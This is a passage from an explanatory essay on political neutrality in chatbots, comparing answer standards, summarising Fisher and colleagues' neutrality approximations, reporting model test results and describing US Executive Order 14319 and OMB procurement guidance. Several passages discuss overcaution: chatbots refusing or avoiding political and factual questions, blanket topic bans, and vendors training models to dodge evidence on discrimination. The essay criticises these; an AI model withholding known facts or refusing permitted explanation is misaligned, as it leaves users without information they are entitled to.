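| Expert opinion | Yes | The likely effects, but no verdict | Medical and social facts, but no verdict |
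| Public opinion | Whatever most people believe | The majority's view | The majority's view in that country and year |
| Equal treatment | Equally good arguments for yes and no | Equally good arguments for and against | Equally good arguments for and against |
| Approval by both parties' supporters | An answer that deniers and believers like equally | An answer that supporters and opponents like equally | An answer that supporters and opponents like equally |
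| Declining | No answer | No verdict | No verdict |

Using public opinion as the standard for a chatbot's answers has a democratic appeal on the tax and on abortion, where each person's values have some claim to count. But a developer would have to choose whose opinion to follow. Irish voters put a ban on abortion into their constitution in 1983 by about two to one, and removed it in 2018 by a similar margin. A chatbot that followed them would have reversed its answer without any change in the moral arguments, and on either date it would have disagreed with the majority in some other country. It would also always disagree with the minority in Ireland. On the climate, a chatbot that followed public opinion would give a false answer whenever most people were wrong.

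Equal treatment works well for the tax and abortion because a good writer can make an honest case for either side. An equally strong case that humans aren't causing global warming would need false or misleading claims. A developer could let the chatbot help a student prepare to debate the subject, as long as it still answered plainly when asked whether humans are causing warming.

Stray and colleagues propose judging answers by whether supporters of both parties approve of them, which has the advantage of letting the people affected judge. They apply this standard to policy disputes and not to settled facts. That limit is necessary because an answer about global warming that pleases both sides equally could easily be vague. The standard is harder to meet in countries with more than two large parties, and it gives little weight to people who support none of them.

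A chatbot can reasonably decline to give its own verdict on abortion. Declining to answer the climate question is a poor response because it withholds something that is known. On the carbon tax, a chatbot could decline to give a verdict and still explain the likely effects, but a blanket rule against political subjects would prevent it from explaining them.

None of these standards gives a good result on all three questions. A mixed standard does better. Under it, a chatbot would follow the evidence on the climate and on the effects of the tax, and treat the two sides equally on whether to introduce the tax and whether to allow abortion. By that standard, agreement with experts clears a chatbot of bias on the first question only. But someone has to decide which questions are factual, and people with a political interest in the answer will dispute the decision.

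### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no chatbot can fully achieve it. Being neutral affirms values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. Doing nothing isn't neutral either, because it helps whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully check whether a developer has succeeded, since its intentions are hidden and the consequences are uncertain. Because a model's answers vary by chance, even one that was neutral on average could be slanted in a particular conversation.

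The argument is persuasive against neutrality between all possible values, but it doesn't show that a chatbot must favour Democrats over Republicans, since supporters of both can accept tolerance and civility. Fisher and colleagues partly concede this, allowing that a more limited neutrality may be possible for people who accept that it rests on such values. They also follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. The table applies each to a user who asks whether abortion should be legal.

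| Approximation | What happens | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | Frustrates users, and is slanted if it refuses one side more often |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts, such as the current law | Stating the current position can sound like endorsing it |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable |
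| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | A labelled slant can still persuade |
| Uniform neutrality | It answers everyone in the same way | The shared answer may itself lean |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own politics | It may reinforce what the user already thinks |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | Publishing a lean doesn't remove it |
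| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among chatbots with different leanings | Most current chatbots lean the same way |

Some of these approaches conflict, since a chatbot can't give everyone the same answer and also mirror each user's politics. On factual questions, presenting every view can make weak positions look as credible as strong ones, a problem Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism." If one side's sources are less accurate, balance may require a chatbot to include worse information.

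The team also sketched a decision tree for choosing among the four approximations that apply to single answers. They admit that it has trouble with some questions, such as whether human activity causes climate change, because people can interpret the tree's own questions differently. So even a written procedure may not settle which questions count as factual.

In a test of four older models, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion, while DeepSeek R1 took a side without labelling it in about 21%. GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and agreed with human checkers on only 75% of a small sample. GPT-4o could also present several viewpoints and still lean left, since it mostly agreed with left-of-centre German parties when researchers made it choose.

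Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the opposite concern by giving several viewpoints in 69% of its answers about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where the team thought it should answer directly. Treating those rights as beyond dispute is a value judgement, though a widely shared one. People have to make some judgements of this kind before they can apply a standard of neutrality.

### Truth and neutrality in US government contracts

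The US government now requires the language models it buys to meet standards of both truth and neutrality. President Trump set this requirement on July 23, 2025, by signing Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order does not regulate the chatbots that companies sell to the public.

The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual requests truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of a dogma. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's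 output unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

Because the order's rule includes the word "intentionally", a lean that a model picked up from web text might not break it, but one that a developer wrote into the model's instructions could. The rule also makes an exception for visible judgements, so a vendor can comply by publishing its system prompt, specifications or test results. This makes it partly a disclosure rule, similar to what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency.

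The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued guidance that December. The guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Kraus (2025) explains in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump’s ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order* that it works mainly through transparency requirements. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, resources for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, and OMB gives pairs of political prompts as an example. The guidance sets no pass mark and names no baseline, such as public or expert opinion.

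Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. In May the Department of Energy (2026) included the two principles in guidance on its own purchases.

On most questions a model can satisfy both principles. It can state that people are warming the climate, describe the likely effects of a carbon tax and set out the arguments about abortion. The principles could conflict when evidence bears on something officials regard as ideology. For instance, the order's description of DEI includes incorporating concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism".

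Suppose a federal employee asks a model whether American employers discriminate by race. Researchers have tested this by sending employers matched job applications under different names, and in many experiments applicants with names common among Black Americans received fewer replies. A truthful answer would include that result. Whether the pattern should be called systemic racism depends partly on the definition, so the model could report the evidence and explain the dispute over the label. That would arguably satisfy both principles, because describing evidence is different from manipulating an answer to favour a dogma.

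A cautious vendor might still train its model to avoid the subject, because an official could judge an answer ideological, and the order lets agencies end a contract for noncompliance and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model. But a model that left out relevant evidence would fail the truth-seeking principle. Neither the order nor the guidance ranks the two principles, so each agency has to decide what to do when they conflict.
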